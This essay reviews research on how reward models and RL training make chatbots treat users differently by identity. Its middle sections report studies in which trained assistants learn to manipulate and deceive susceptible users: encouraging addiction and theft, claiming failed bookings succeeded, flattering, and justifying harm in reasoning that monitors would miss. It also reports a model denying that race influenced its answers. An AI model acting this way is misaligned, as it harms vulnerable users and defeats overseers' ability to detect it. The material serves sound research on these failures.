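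They measured group differences in several ways. DiscrimEval presents yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measures how the log-odds of "yes" change with the person's group. Difference Awareness includes multiple-choice questions where the right answer is to treat groups equally. For open-ended responses, three language models judged whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would be the same for the other group, and whether the response commented on race or gender unprompted.

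Ordinary GRPO made the assistant more helpful, according to the reward model's scores on prompts that mentioned no group. But it also produced the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on the equal-treatment questions of any method tested, and all four ratings of open-ended responses fell. Before training, responses written for the two groups received nearly the same reward model scores under the same prompt. After training, the responses written for a group scored clearly higher under that group's prompt.

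This is good evidence that GRPO can increase group differences even when equal treatment is appropriate for every training prompt. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the starting model was unhelpful as well as even-handed. Longer and more specific answers leave more room for differences, regardless of which answers the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI found the opposite in its own models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) changed only the user's name and asked GPT-4o whether the paired responses reinforced harmful gender stereotypes. On 19 selected types of request, such as writing a story or giving career advice, ratings of harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before. In one example, the user asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini told "Melissa" that this was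 a ratio of adults to infants and told "Anthony" that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that the answer was 11.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's models had ordinary fine-tuning, so they already had stereotypes that reinforcement learning could reduce, whereas Demir and colleagues had removed references to people from the starting model's fine-tuning data. Eloundou and colleagues note that other measures against bias may have contributed to the improvement. A name is also a weaker cue than "I'm a black person", and harmful stereotypes are a narrower category than all differences in advice or tone. In Shapira and colleagues' account, reinforcement learning reduces a behaviour when the reward model scores it lower than the alternatives, and a wrong answer about infants should score low whoever the user is.

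Amplification also occurs outside reward models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained language models on examples with a known balance of opinions and found that their answers became more lopsided than the examples. This happened for every model and demographic attribute tested, even on questions from the training data. The size of the effect depended more on the training method than on the model. These results concern which opinions a model expresses, not how it treats different askers, but they show that training can enlarge a modest imbalance in the data.

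### Four countermeasures

Demir and colleagues tried four changes to GRPO. Three also use the reward model to compare the two versions of a prompt, which GRPO never does. In the formulas below, r is a response to prompt x, r′ is a response to the swapped prompt x′, and swap(r) is r with its demographic words exchanged, so "she" becomes "he".

Response Matching penalizes the difference between the assistant's next-word probabilities under x and x′ at each step of a response. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended responses, because the penalty didn't stop the model from inserting short demographic phrases, after which the two responses diverged. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, a model trained this way gave a white user general financial advice. It gave a Black user similar advice but also mentioned Black-led institutions and churches and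 included dubious statistics about Black savers.

Reward Symmetrization replaces a response's score with its average under the two prompts:

½ [s(x, r) + s(x′, swap(r))]

A response that scores well only under its own prompt loses its advantage. But the method doesn't penalize the gap between a response's two scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5. The method reduced stereotypes, but the assistant began adding unrequested paragraphs about race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that these paragraphs score well under both prompts.

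Reward Expectation Matching leaves individual scores alone and penalizes the gap between the two groups' averages:

½ [average s(x, r) − average s(x′, r′)]²

The two averages come from different prompts, so comparing them again includes the constant shift. If the assistant gave white and Black users identical responses, the white prompt's average would still be about 0.24 higher. Training could then close the gap only by making the responses differ, for example by giving white users slightly worse ones.

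Transformed Reward Expectation Matching fixes this by making each comparison under one prompt:

½ [average s(x, r) − average s(x, swap(r′))]² + ½ [average s(x′, r′) − average s(x′, swap(r))]²

Under a woman's prompt, for instance, the method compares the responses written for women with the responses written for men after changing "he" to "she". Any constant shift for that prompt affects both averages equally, so it cancels. This method got the highest ratings for open-ended responses, and most of its remaining failures were unnecessary comments or disclaimers.

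All four methods made the assistant about as helpful as ordinary GRPO did, but none kept it as even-handed as the starting model. Even with the transformed method, responses written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher under that group's prompt than responses written for the other group, which corresponds to winning 60% to 73% of comparisons. Averaged over the two groups, this gap is the same quantity as the own-prompt bonus, which was 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender at the start, though those starting figures exclude responses with demographic words.

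The results for Reward Symmetrization suggest that the reward model's bonus is not the whole cause. That method gives a response and its swapped version the same score, so the reward can't favour different content for different groups, yet group differences still grew. One possible reason is that training also magnifies the assistant's existing tendencies. Suppose the assistant comments on race in 1% of its responses to one prompt and 2% of its responses to the other. If the reward model scores such comments equally under both prompts, and training multiplies their odds by 50, the shares become 34% and 51%, and the gap grows from 1 point to 17.

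Doubling the weight on the transformed method's penalty narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further, but it also lowered helpfulness, accuracy on the equal-treatment questions, and the ratings of open-ended responses.

Demir and colleagues also trained assistants on a mixture of prompts, applying a countermeasure only to the invariant pairs. The judges rated responses to the dependent pairs worse than the starting model's after ordinary GRPO, but about as good after Reward Symmetrization or the transformed method. However, the assistant trained with the transformed method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer was to treat groups differently, and the DiscrimEval gap was equally large with or without a countermeasure. So the assistant seems to have partly learned when demographics matter, but not reliably.

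These experiments used one reward model, one small assistant and two demographic contrasts. The ratings of individual responses were noisy, with only fair agreement between the three judges after correcting for chance. Each judge also saw one response at a time and had to imagine how the assistant would have answered the other group. The results also depended on the test. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO looked no more biased than the starting model, even though its open-ended responses were getting worse.

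### One response under several profiles

Chameleon is a dataset of psychological profiles inferred from Reddit posts. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, which introduced it, used six typical profiles to test three reward models. GPT-4o wrote one response to each of 127 questions without knowing anything about the user. The reward models then scored that response with no profile and with each of the six. The effects of two of the profiles, in standard deviations relative to no profile, were:

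| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

The paper concludes that training with ArmoRM would teach an assistant to prioritize distressed users, while training with Skywork would teach it to deprioritize them. The experiment can't show this because it used only one response per question. If a profile shifted the scores of all responses equally, the figures would look the same, and GRPO would subtract out the shift. For DeBERTa and Skywork, most of the effect comes from adding any profile at all, since the distressed and driven users differ by no more than 0.1.

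The paper also proposes that assistants should adapt to a user's state of mind, but that the same response should get the same score whoever the user is. These principles conflict because if a reward model scores each response identically for every user, the same response scores highest for everyone, and training does not reward adapting. A response written without knowledge of the user's distress may deserve a lower score once the prompt mentions that distress. In the tutoring example, a hint should score above a worked solution for experts and below it for novices.

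The dataset also offers evidence on whether user types are stable. It contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 people, each of whom had posted in at least three forums. Language models estimated 26 psychological traits for every post. About 74% of the variance in these estimates was between posts by the same person, and the rest was between people. If an anxious message usually reflects the moment rather than the person, comparing two responses given to one user on different days may not hold user type fixed.

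However, these percentages are hard to interpret. The 74% includes measurement error, which was probably large, because the two methods used to estimate each trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The 26% is inflated, as the paper acknowledges, because an average of three posts still contains noise. Even if people did not differ, their three-post averages would have a third of the variance of single posts. Without a correction for this, a calculation would attribute (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25% of the variance to differences between people. Some of the variation within people seems real, since posts in a forum about suicide showed more signs of anxiety and low mood, but the data can't establish how much of the 74% is real.

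### Identity in the response instead of the prompt

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on public preference data, then added sentences such as "I am a woman." to the beginning of responses. One model was trained on comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, where the comment with more upvotes counts as the preferred response. Given two copies of the same comment, it scored the copy that began "I am a woman." higher than the unchanged copy 98.8% of the time. When two different comments were compared, adding that sentence only to the one with fewer upvotes lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, from 79%.

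Preference training seems to have caused much of this. The underlying language models differed in which identities they favoured, but after training they favoured similar ones. On the Reddit data, the trained models usually preferred "woman" to "man" and "black" to "white", the reverse of the bias that Demir and colleagues found in Skywork's scores. Training on three copies of each comparison, with randomly chosen identity sentences, made the reward models much less sensitive to identity, with little loss of accuracy.

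But "I am a woman." at the start of a response describes the person answering. On a forum, readers may have reasons to care who is giving the advice. So the experiment can't show how a reward model scores responses to a woman who asks for advice.

It also gives the two responses different identities, whereas GRPO compares responses to one user. In the control condition, which is the nearest equivalent, both responses began with the same sentence, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal rankings, because the sentence could correct some comparisons and make as many others wrong.

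### Dialects and opinions

Two other studies used designs that can detect whether the ranking of responses changes with the user. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on every combination of prompts and responses in White Mainstream English and African American Language, the variety of English associated with Black communities in the United States. All 17 models scored mainstream responses higher, whichever dialect the prompt used. The average lead was 0.62 standard deviations after mainstream prompts and 0.57 after prompts in African American Language, so the user's dialect made little difference to the ranking.

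Whether this is unfair to speakers of African American Language depends on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. If it is unfair, the cause is that the reward model applies the same preference to everyone, so a test that checks only whether scores depend on the user would miss the problem.

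Mire and colleagues found one difference that GRPO would not cancel. When both the prompt and the responses were in African American Language, the reward models were on average 4 points less accurate at picking the better response than when both were in mainstream English. In one case, a model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured revealing it once the exchange was translated into African American Language. Software produced the translations, so unnatural text may have caused some of the errors. On texts written by people, the models' preferences between the two dialects were mixed.

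Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scored every possible answer to survey questions and converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%, which removes any constant added to all the scores. Adding a demographic description to the prompt had little effect on how closely seven older reward models matched the opinions of the group described, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. In most cases, the models matched the group better without the description. On a separate test, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped statements and one less likely. So a stated identity can change a reward model's rankings without making them suit people with that identity any better.

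### From preference labels to delayed outcomes

These audits show that rankings can depend on who is asking and that training can increase this dependence. Because the reward models learned from preferences, such as people's choices between responses or upvotes on a forum, the audits don't show how large the dependence would be if the reward came from delayed outcomes.

Scores could depend more or less on who is asking if the reward model were trained on quiz results. The constant shifts would probably be much bigger, since experts' average pass rate in the tutoring example is 35 points higher than novices'. Changes in its rankings would depend on how much the effects of responses actually differ between students. Quiz results don't contain raters' assumptions about what men or women like to hear, which might reduce unwarranted differences. But they are noisier than preference labels, which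 makes it easier for a reward model to pick up cues that predicted success only by chance.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on delayed outcomes from real users, scored several responses under swapped prompts, and then checked whether training the assistant widened the differences.

*Sherpa* (2026) has part of the right design. It trains a tutor on how much a simulated student's chance of solving a problem rises after tutoring. It compares tutoring sessions in groups that share a problem and a student type, so baseline differences cancel. It also divides rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so student types for whom the choice of tutoring matters more keep more influence on training. But the students are language models tested immediately after the lesson, and the reward comes directly from those tests, so there is no learned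 reward model to audit. Macina and colleagues, who used a single simulated student, recommend training against a more diverse set of simulated students.

Zhu and colleagues tested their trained mental health chatbot in a three-week experiment with about 6,700 real users in each group. It raised the share of users who came back within a week by 2.6 percentage points. As with the paracetamol results, this is an average, and the effect could be negative for some users. To find out, researchers would have to compare the effect across types of user. They would then need a prompt swap test to check whether the reward model had learned the difference.

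## What if the measured outcome rewards exploiting some users?

A reward model can correctly learn how each type of user responds, with no confounding and no accidental cues, and still train the assistant to harm people. It learns from the outcome the company recorded, which may be a poor measure of what is good for the user.

Suppose the tutor can respond to a wrong answer by correcting it or by praising the student and moving on. The company records whether the student clicks thumbs-up. Suppose also that one student in ten badly wants approval.

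| Effect of praise instead of correction | Thumbs-up rate | Pass rate a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Most students (90%) | −20 points | −15 points |
| Approval-seeking students (10%) | +40 points | −15 points |
| All students | −14 points | −15 points |

A randomized experiment would confirm every figure in the table. Praise causes approval-seeking students to click thumbs-up more often. Comparing responses within one student doesn't remove this effect, because it isn't a baseline difference between students.

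The ratings show a crossing interaction, but the quiz results show none, since praise lowers every student's pass rate by 15 points. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the students would learn praise's average effect on ratings, −14 points, and the tutor would correct everyone. A model that could distinguish them would make things worse by training the tutor to praise the approval-seeking students. The overall thumbs-up rate would rise by 4 points, but the overall pass rate would fall by 1.5, entirely because of lower pass rates among the approval-seeking students, who are one in ten.

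### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round of training, a language model played the users and rated the assistant's responses from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the assistant on both groups using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single responses labeled good or bad, and began the next round with the updated assistant.

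They built four settings from about 130,000 invented opening situations:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A risky choice that felt good at first | To leave out the risks |
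| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The main assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in most of these settings at the start, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In one conversation, the trained assistant encouraged a pharmacist with a lottery addiction to take medication from work and sell it. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model also became more harmful.

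At first, all the users were gameable, meaning that the assistant could get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, so they mixed in users who rated harmful responses badly. Each user came with background notes, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the assistant, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

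This procedure generally sampled one conversation per opening situation, so it favoured users who gave the highest ratings instead of comparing two responses to the same user. Thumbs-up examples made up a sixteenth (6.25%) of the conversations, so a 2% minority of users could in principle supply nearly a third of them. Within-user contrasts would remove that advantage, but a gameable user would still rate encouragement above caution, so training would still push the model towards encouragement.

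The notes didn't have to mention gullibility. In further runs, half the users were gameable, and Williams and colleagues varied what set them apart:

| Difference between gameable users and others | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes hinting at a favourite colour, red or blue | The assistant learned to target them faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility |
| No notes, but a fairly revealing first message | Also faster |
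| No notes, and a first message that revealed little | The assistant struggled with one turn of conversation but not with two |
| Identical first messages | 75% of conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20% for others |

The colour result shows that the assistant can use any proxy for gullibility to target users. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the assistant more careful with that user at first, and so slower to learn that harmful responses were rewarded.

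The rarer susceptible users are, the stronger the proxy must be. In the tutoring example, praise gets more thumbs-up on average only if the student is more than one-third likely to be approval-seeking. If 10% of students are approval-seeking, a cue has to be more than 4.5 times as common among them as among other students. If 2% are, it has to be about 25 times as common. The background notes easily met that standard because another language model wrote them with instructions to give the two groups different traits. Real users rarely reveal their group so clearly, though several weaker cues could be enough together.

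A blog post about the experiments, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. This is plausible for learning the cue, since a large company could have millions of such conversations even if they were a tiny fraction of all conversations. But the share matters when the cue is uncertain, because the assistant risks bad ratings from users it misidentifies.

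### Why the countermeasures failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the assistant looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were gameable, those scores were no worse than before training, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

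They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in therapy talk the assistant still became harmful, even though the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. According to the blog post, mildly encouraging responses passed the filter and got better ratings than neutral ones, and the assistant extrapolated from that difference. Eventually the filter was rejecting almost every conversation, but the assistant kept getting worse.

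In booking assistance, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant instead began asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed this, even though its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

Williams and colleagues had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it responded. In that reasoning, the assistant nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who read it for signs of bad intent might find none.

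Simulation can't establish how many real people would reward harmful advice, or how recognizable those people would be. A language model played the users by following a prompt, and the researchers designed some of those users to be gameable. The booking tool always failed. In the action-advice simulations, harmful choices led to good experiences and then to better ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations would produce more manipulation.

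They respond that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgments taught models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. That is good evidence that people can reward deception, but the evaluators were anonymous to the models, so the models could not target the most susceptible ones.

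### Hearts and thumbs from real users

In an experiment with real users of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on the predicted chance of a heart, then randomly assigned users to them. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness fell by 4%.

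Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some cases the assistant said goodbye on every turn. The reward model also penalized some valid refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to offset the penalty.

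Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The warmer assistant may have comforted people who needed it, or users in these conversations may have been easier to please with warmth. The experiment recorded only hearts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict retention. Users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But enthusiastic people may both leave hearts and stay, so the correlation doesn't show that getting a response worth a heart makes anyone more likely to return.

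### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of users made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

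Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small randomized test liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive signals from users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four OpenAI employees who said that users in the test preferred the sycophantic version's responses and were also more likely to come back to it each day. The immediate and the delayed measure therefore both favoured the version that OpenAI soon withdrew. The report, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler diagnosis than OpenAI's. It concludes that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

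The rollback is good evidence that ratings from real users can reward flattery, but not that the model had learned to target susceptible people. The flattery seems to have been general, and many users complained about it immediately. If the model had flattered only the people who welcomed it, fewer users would probably have complained, and OpenAI might have taken longer to notice.

The harm seems to have been uneven. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases involved several versions of the model, including the one OpenAI returned to after the rollback, and they don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of those users had stopped using ChatGPT, the average return rate would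 have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and if they had used it more, the average would have risen slightly.

### Learning from what users write next

Newer methods replace clicks with the user's next message, which contains more information because the user may explain what was wrong. Three of these methods have used WildChat, a public dataset of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

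*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which has two versions. In the first, when a follow-up asks for a correction, the model rewrites its earlier response to make it, and training favours the rewrite over the original. About 27% of user messages in WildChat contain this kind of feedback. In the second, the model writes 64 responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

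In both versions, a language model summarizes each user's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes statistics or wants explanations for beginners. The assistant sees this persona during training. In the second version, the reward model sees it too.

The persona describes what the user seems to want. If someone regularly pushes back until the assistant agrees, an accurate persona would include a preference for agreement, and a response that agreed would count as well personalized. The method offers some protection by discarding rewrites that score lower than the original and filtering the data for general quality. Without this filtering, the first version improved results on the main user-based test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with it. But the reward model that compares the rewrites also uses the persona, so rewrites that agree with the user may pass if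 the user likes agreement.

Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge how well the responses suited the user's persona and request. In a separate study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models' responses to the original model's 73% and 74% of the time. They were judging someone else's conversations, and nobody checked whether the original users would have been better off.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-ups by how satisfied the user seemed, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained one reward model on 186,000 responses labeled this way. The labels are pooled across users without comparing responses to the same user, so user-level confounding remains. The reward model has no user-specific input, but it can still learn proxies for user type from the conversation history.

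Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request. They had a language model look for unjustified complaints of this kind, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Leaving out this step had a striking effect on their smaller reward model:

| | With corrected labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is unsafe | 90.4% | 28.5% |
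| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

This supports the idea that a few examples can matter a great deal. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because leaving out both this step and another cleaning step gave 39.7% on unsafe requests, better than leaving out this step alone. Complaints about refusals are also fairly easy to spot, but to catch a user thanking the assistant for bad advice, a filter would have to recognize that the advice was bad.

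The third method doesn't use a reward model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model the user's next message and recompute how likely it would have been to write each word of its previous response:

signal for a word = log (probability given the follow-up / probability without it)

Training reinforces words that become more likely given the user's follow-up and discourages those that become less likely. If a user asked for only "yes" or "no" and complains about getting a sentence, the extra words become less likely. An unrelated follow-up produces almost no signal.

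This method can quickly personalize a model trained on one person's conversations. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's responses beat the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. It could also adapt quickly to a user who welcomed flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the follow-up.

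None of the three methods distinguishes users who benefit from a response from users who are susceptible to it, because each method learns from how the user reacts. They also learn little directly from users who don't write back. In the curated dataset that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, around 6,000 of about 20,000 conversations ended after one response. Some of those users had probably got what they needed, while others had given up or believed something false.

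### Would delayed outcomes reveal the harm?

OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The new weighting would help if the later outcome depended on whether the response had done the user any good.

In the tutoring example, the quiz meets this condition. Praise lowers the pass rate by 15 points for both groups, so a reward model trained on quiz results would favour correction for everyone, even if it could identify the approval-seeking students.

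Suppose the company instead records whether students are still using the tutor a month later. Praise lowers retention by 5 points for most students, who notice that they aren't learning. It raises retention by 20 points for approval-seeking students, who enjoy the praise and still need help because they have learned less. This outcome is measured three weeks after the quiz, yet it rewards praising the same students as the thumbs-up did. It would also penalize a tutor that taught a student so well that the student no longer needed it.

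OpenAI seems aware of this problem. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that spending less time with ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But the company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as a sign that the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and shared a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

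In a study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab points out that this is a correlation. Lonely people may use chatbots more, which would be a baseline difference. Still, a company can't assume that its heaviest users are the ones it is helping most.

Attachment to a product is similarly hard to interpret. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Roughly 100,000 people were still using it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Their loyalty could reflect a real benefit, dependence, or both, and we can't tell which from usage data alone.

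Even an outcome that tracks benefit may detect only some kinds of harm. In the booking simulation, checking whether the user held a valid ticket on the day of travel would expose the assistant's lies. It would miss users whom the assistant had talked out of travelling, since they would no longer expect to have a ticket. Checking whether users made the trip they first asked about would detect this, but it would also penalize good advice against a bad trip. The outcome must also be measured late enough for harm to appear, since someone advised to take up smoking may still be pleased with the advice a week after starting.

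Companies will probably combine immediate and delayed signals, because delayed ones are scarce and noisy. Suppose the tutoring company's reward gives a weight w to passing the quiz and 1 − w to a thumbs-up. For an approval-seeking student, praise changes the reward by

−15w + 40(1 − w)

This is negative only if w is above 40/55, or about 73%. With equal weights, the tutor would still learn to praise these students if it could identify them.

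The company could miss the need for so much weight on the quiz if it looked only at averages over all students. On average, praise lowers the thumbs-up rate by 14 points and the pass rate by 15, so thumbs-up looks like an excellent substitute for a quiz that takes a week. The disagreement appears only when the company compares the two outcomes separately for each type of student, and that comparison needs enough approval-seeking students. If 1,000 students were randomly assigned to praise or correction, only about 50 in each group would be approval-seeking, too few to reliably measure a 15-point effect on their quiz results.

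## When is dependence on user type legitimate personalization, and when is it bias?

A real difference in effects between users doesn't settle whether a company should adapt to it. Hints help experts pass the quiz, and approval-seeking students give praise a thumbs-up, but only the first effect gives a tutor a good reason to treat students differently.

Treating everyone alike can also be wrong. Someone who asks which cancer screenings they need should get an answer that fits their anatomy, because a single answer would mislead many people. Researchers have proposed four main rules for when a system's answers may depend on who the user is.

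### Give everyone the same answer unless the facts differ

The strictest rule is that a protected trait, such as race or sex, should make no difference. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave this idea a precise form. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) writes it as

p(Ŷ_a(u) | x, a) = p(Ŷ_a′(u) | x, a)

Here Ŷ is the system's prediction, x is what the system knows about a person, a is the person's actual trait, a′ is a different one, and u stands for background factors that the trait doesn't influence. The prediction must be the same as it would have been if the person's trait had been a′.

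Counterfactual fairness is stricter than a prompt swap test. Suppose a student writes technically because they are an expert. A swap test changes the stated label but keeps the technical wording. Counterfactual fairness compares the student with the same student had they never become an expert, who would have written plainly. A reward model that ignored the label and relied on the wording would pass the swap test but violate counterfactual fairness.

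If expertise were a protected trait, the definition would forbid giving experts hints, so a developer first has to decide which traits to protect. The definition still allows protected traits to be used. Kusner and colleagues propose using them to compensate for social biases, and they acknowledge a trade-off with accuracy.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object that the field has come to treat any difference between groups as unfair. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They built eight of their own, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a way that matters and 1,000 where they don't. One fact that a model should recognize, for example, is that the US draft applies to men and not to women. They score models on two measures:

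difference awareness = A / (all questions where the groups differ)

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of times the model correctly picks out a group when the groups differ, and F is the number of times it picks out a group when they don't. A model that always picked out a group, and chose the right one whenever the groups differed, would score 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

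Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two standard fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged awareness of differences led models to report nonexistent differences as well as real ones.

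These were 2024 models answering multiple-choice questions about groups rather than about the person asking. The correct answer to "Does the US draft apply to women?" is the same for every user, while the correct answer to "Could I be drafted?" depends on who is asking.

Defenders of equal treatment can accept this objection by allowing an exception when the trait changes what a correct answer contains, as Demir and colleagues did with their "dependent" prompts. One reason to allow it, given in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), is that notions of fairness that conflict with the actual causal relationships can lead to undesirable outcomes. But the exception doesn't cover the choice between a hint and a worked solution, because both can be correct. Experts would therefore get the same worked solution as everyone else, although hints suit them better.

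### Adapt only when the user asks

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues argue that a chatbot should use a person's identity only when that person wants it to. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods in the United States. Some requests included "keep in mind, I am Black", which they treat as asking for personalization. Others only used a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organization the user volunteered for.

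All seven chatbots responded to the explicit statements. They also responded, less strongly, to the associated mentions, and barely at all to dialect. The chatbots often denied it afterwards. When Black users asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about neighbourhoods, its suggestions had the following average share of Black residents:

| Situation | Black residents |
|---|---|
| The request gave no sign of the user's race | 12.5% |
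| The request did, but the model denied that race had influenced it | 17.1% |
| The request did, and the model acknowledged the influence | 36.5% |

Some of the influence the model denied may have been reasonable. A person who volunteers with an organization that serves Black communities may want to live near it, whatever their race.

The main difficulty with this rule is that the default answer isn't neutral. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to disclose theirs to get equally well-matched recommendations. Disclosing it didn't guarantee a good answer either. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black population, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

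In tutoring, the students who would gain most from adaptation may not know to ask for it, such as a beginner who has never heard that worked examples help beginners. Kantharuban and colleagues partly address this problem by also calling for chatbots to disclose when identity has influenced a response and to let users control that influence. A tutor could do this by offering a worked solution, explaining why, and letting the student switch to a hint.

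A model must also be able to tell a request for personalization from a mere mention of the user's demographics. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested this in eight models that take speech as input. In one test, the models chose between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations without being asked to personalize. Adding the speaker's age in text raised the share of stereotyped choices by 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9 for young ones. For gender, the models that stereotyped less also tended to personalize less when asked. The models seem to be generally sensitive to demographic information rather than able to tell when to use it.

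### Adapt within limits set by society

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, start from the view that people legitimately want different things from a language model. A company that trains one model on the judgments of a few dozen paid raters has already personalized it, but to the raters. Kirk and colleagues would let users choose, within limits set at three levels:

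| Level | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | The model's provider, following the law | What no version may produce, such as terrorist content |
| Optional rules | The provider of the model or of the application | Further limits and duties, such as presenting several views on a contested topic |
| Personal preferences | The user | Everything else, such as tone and length |

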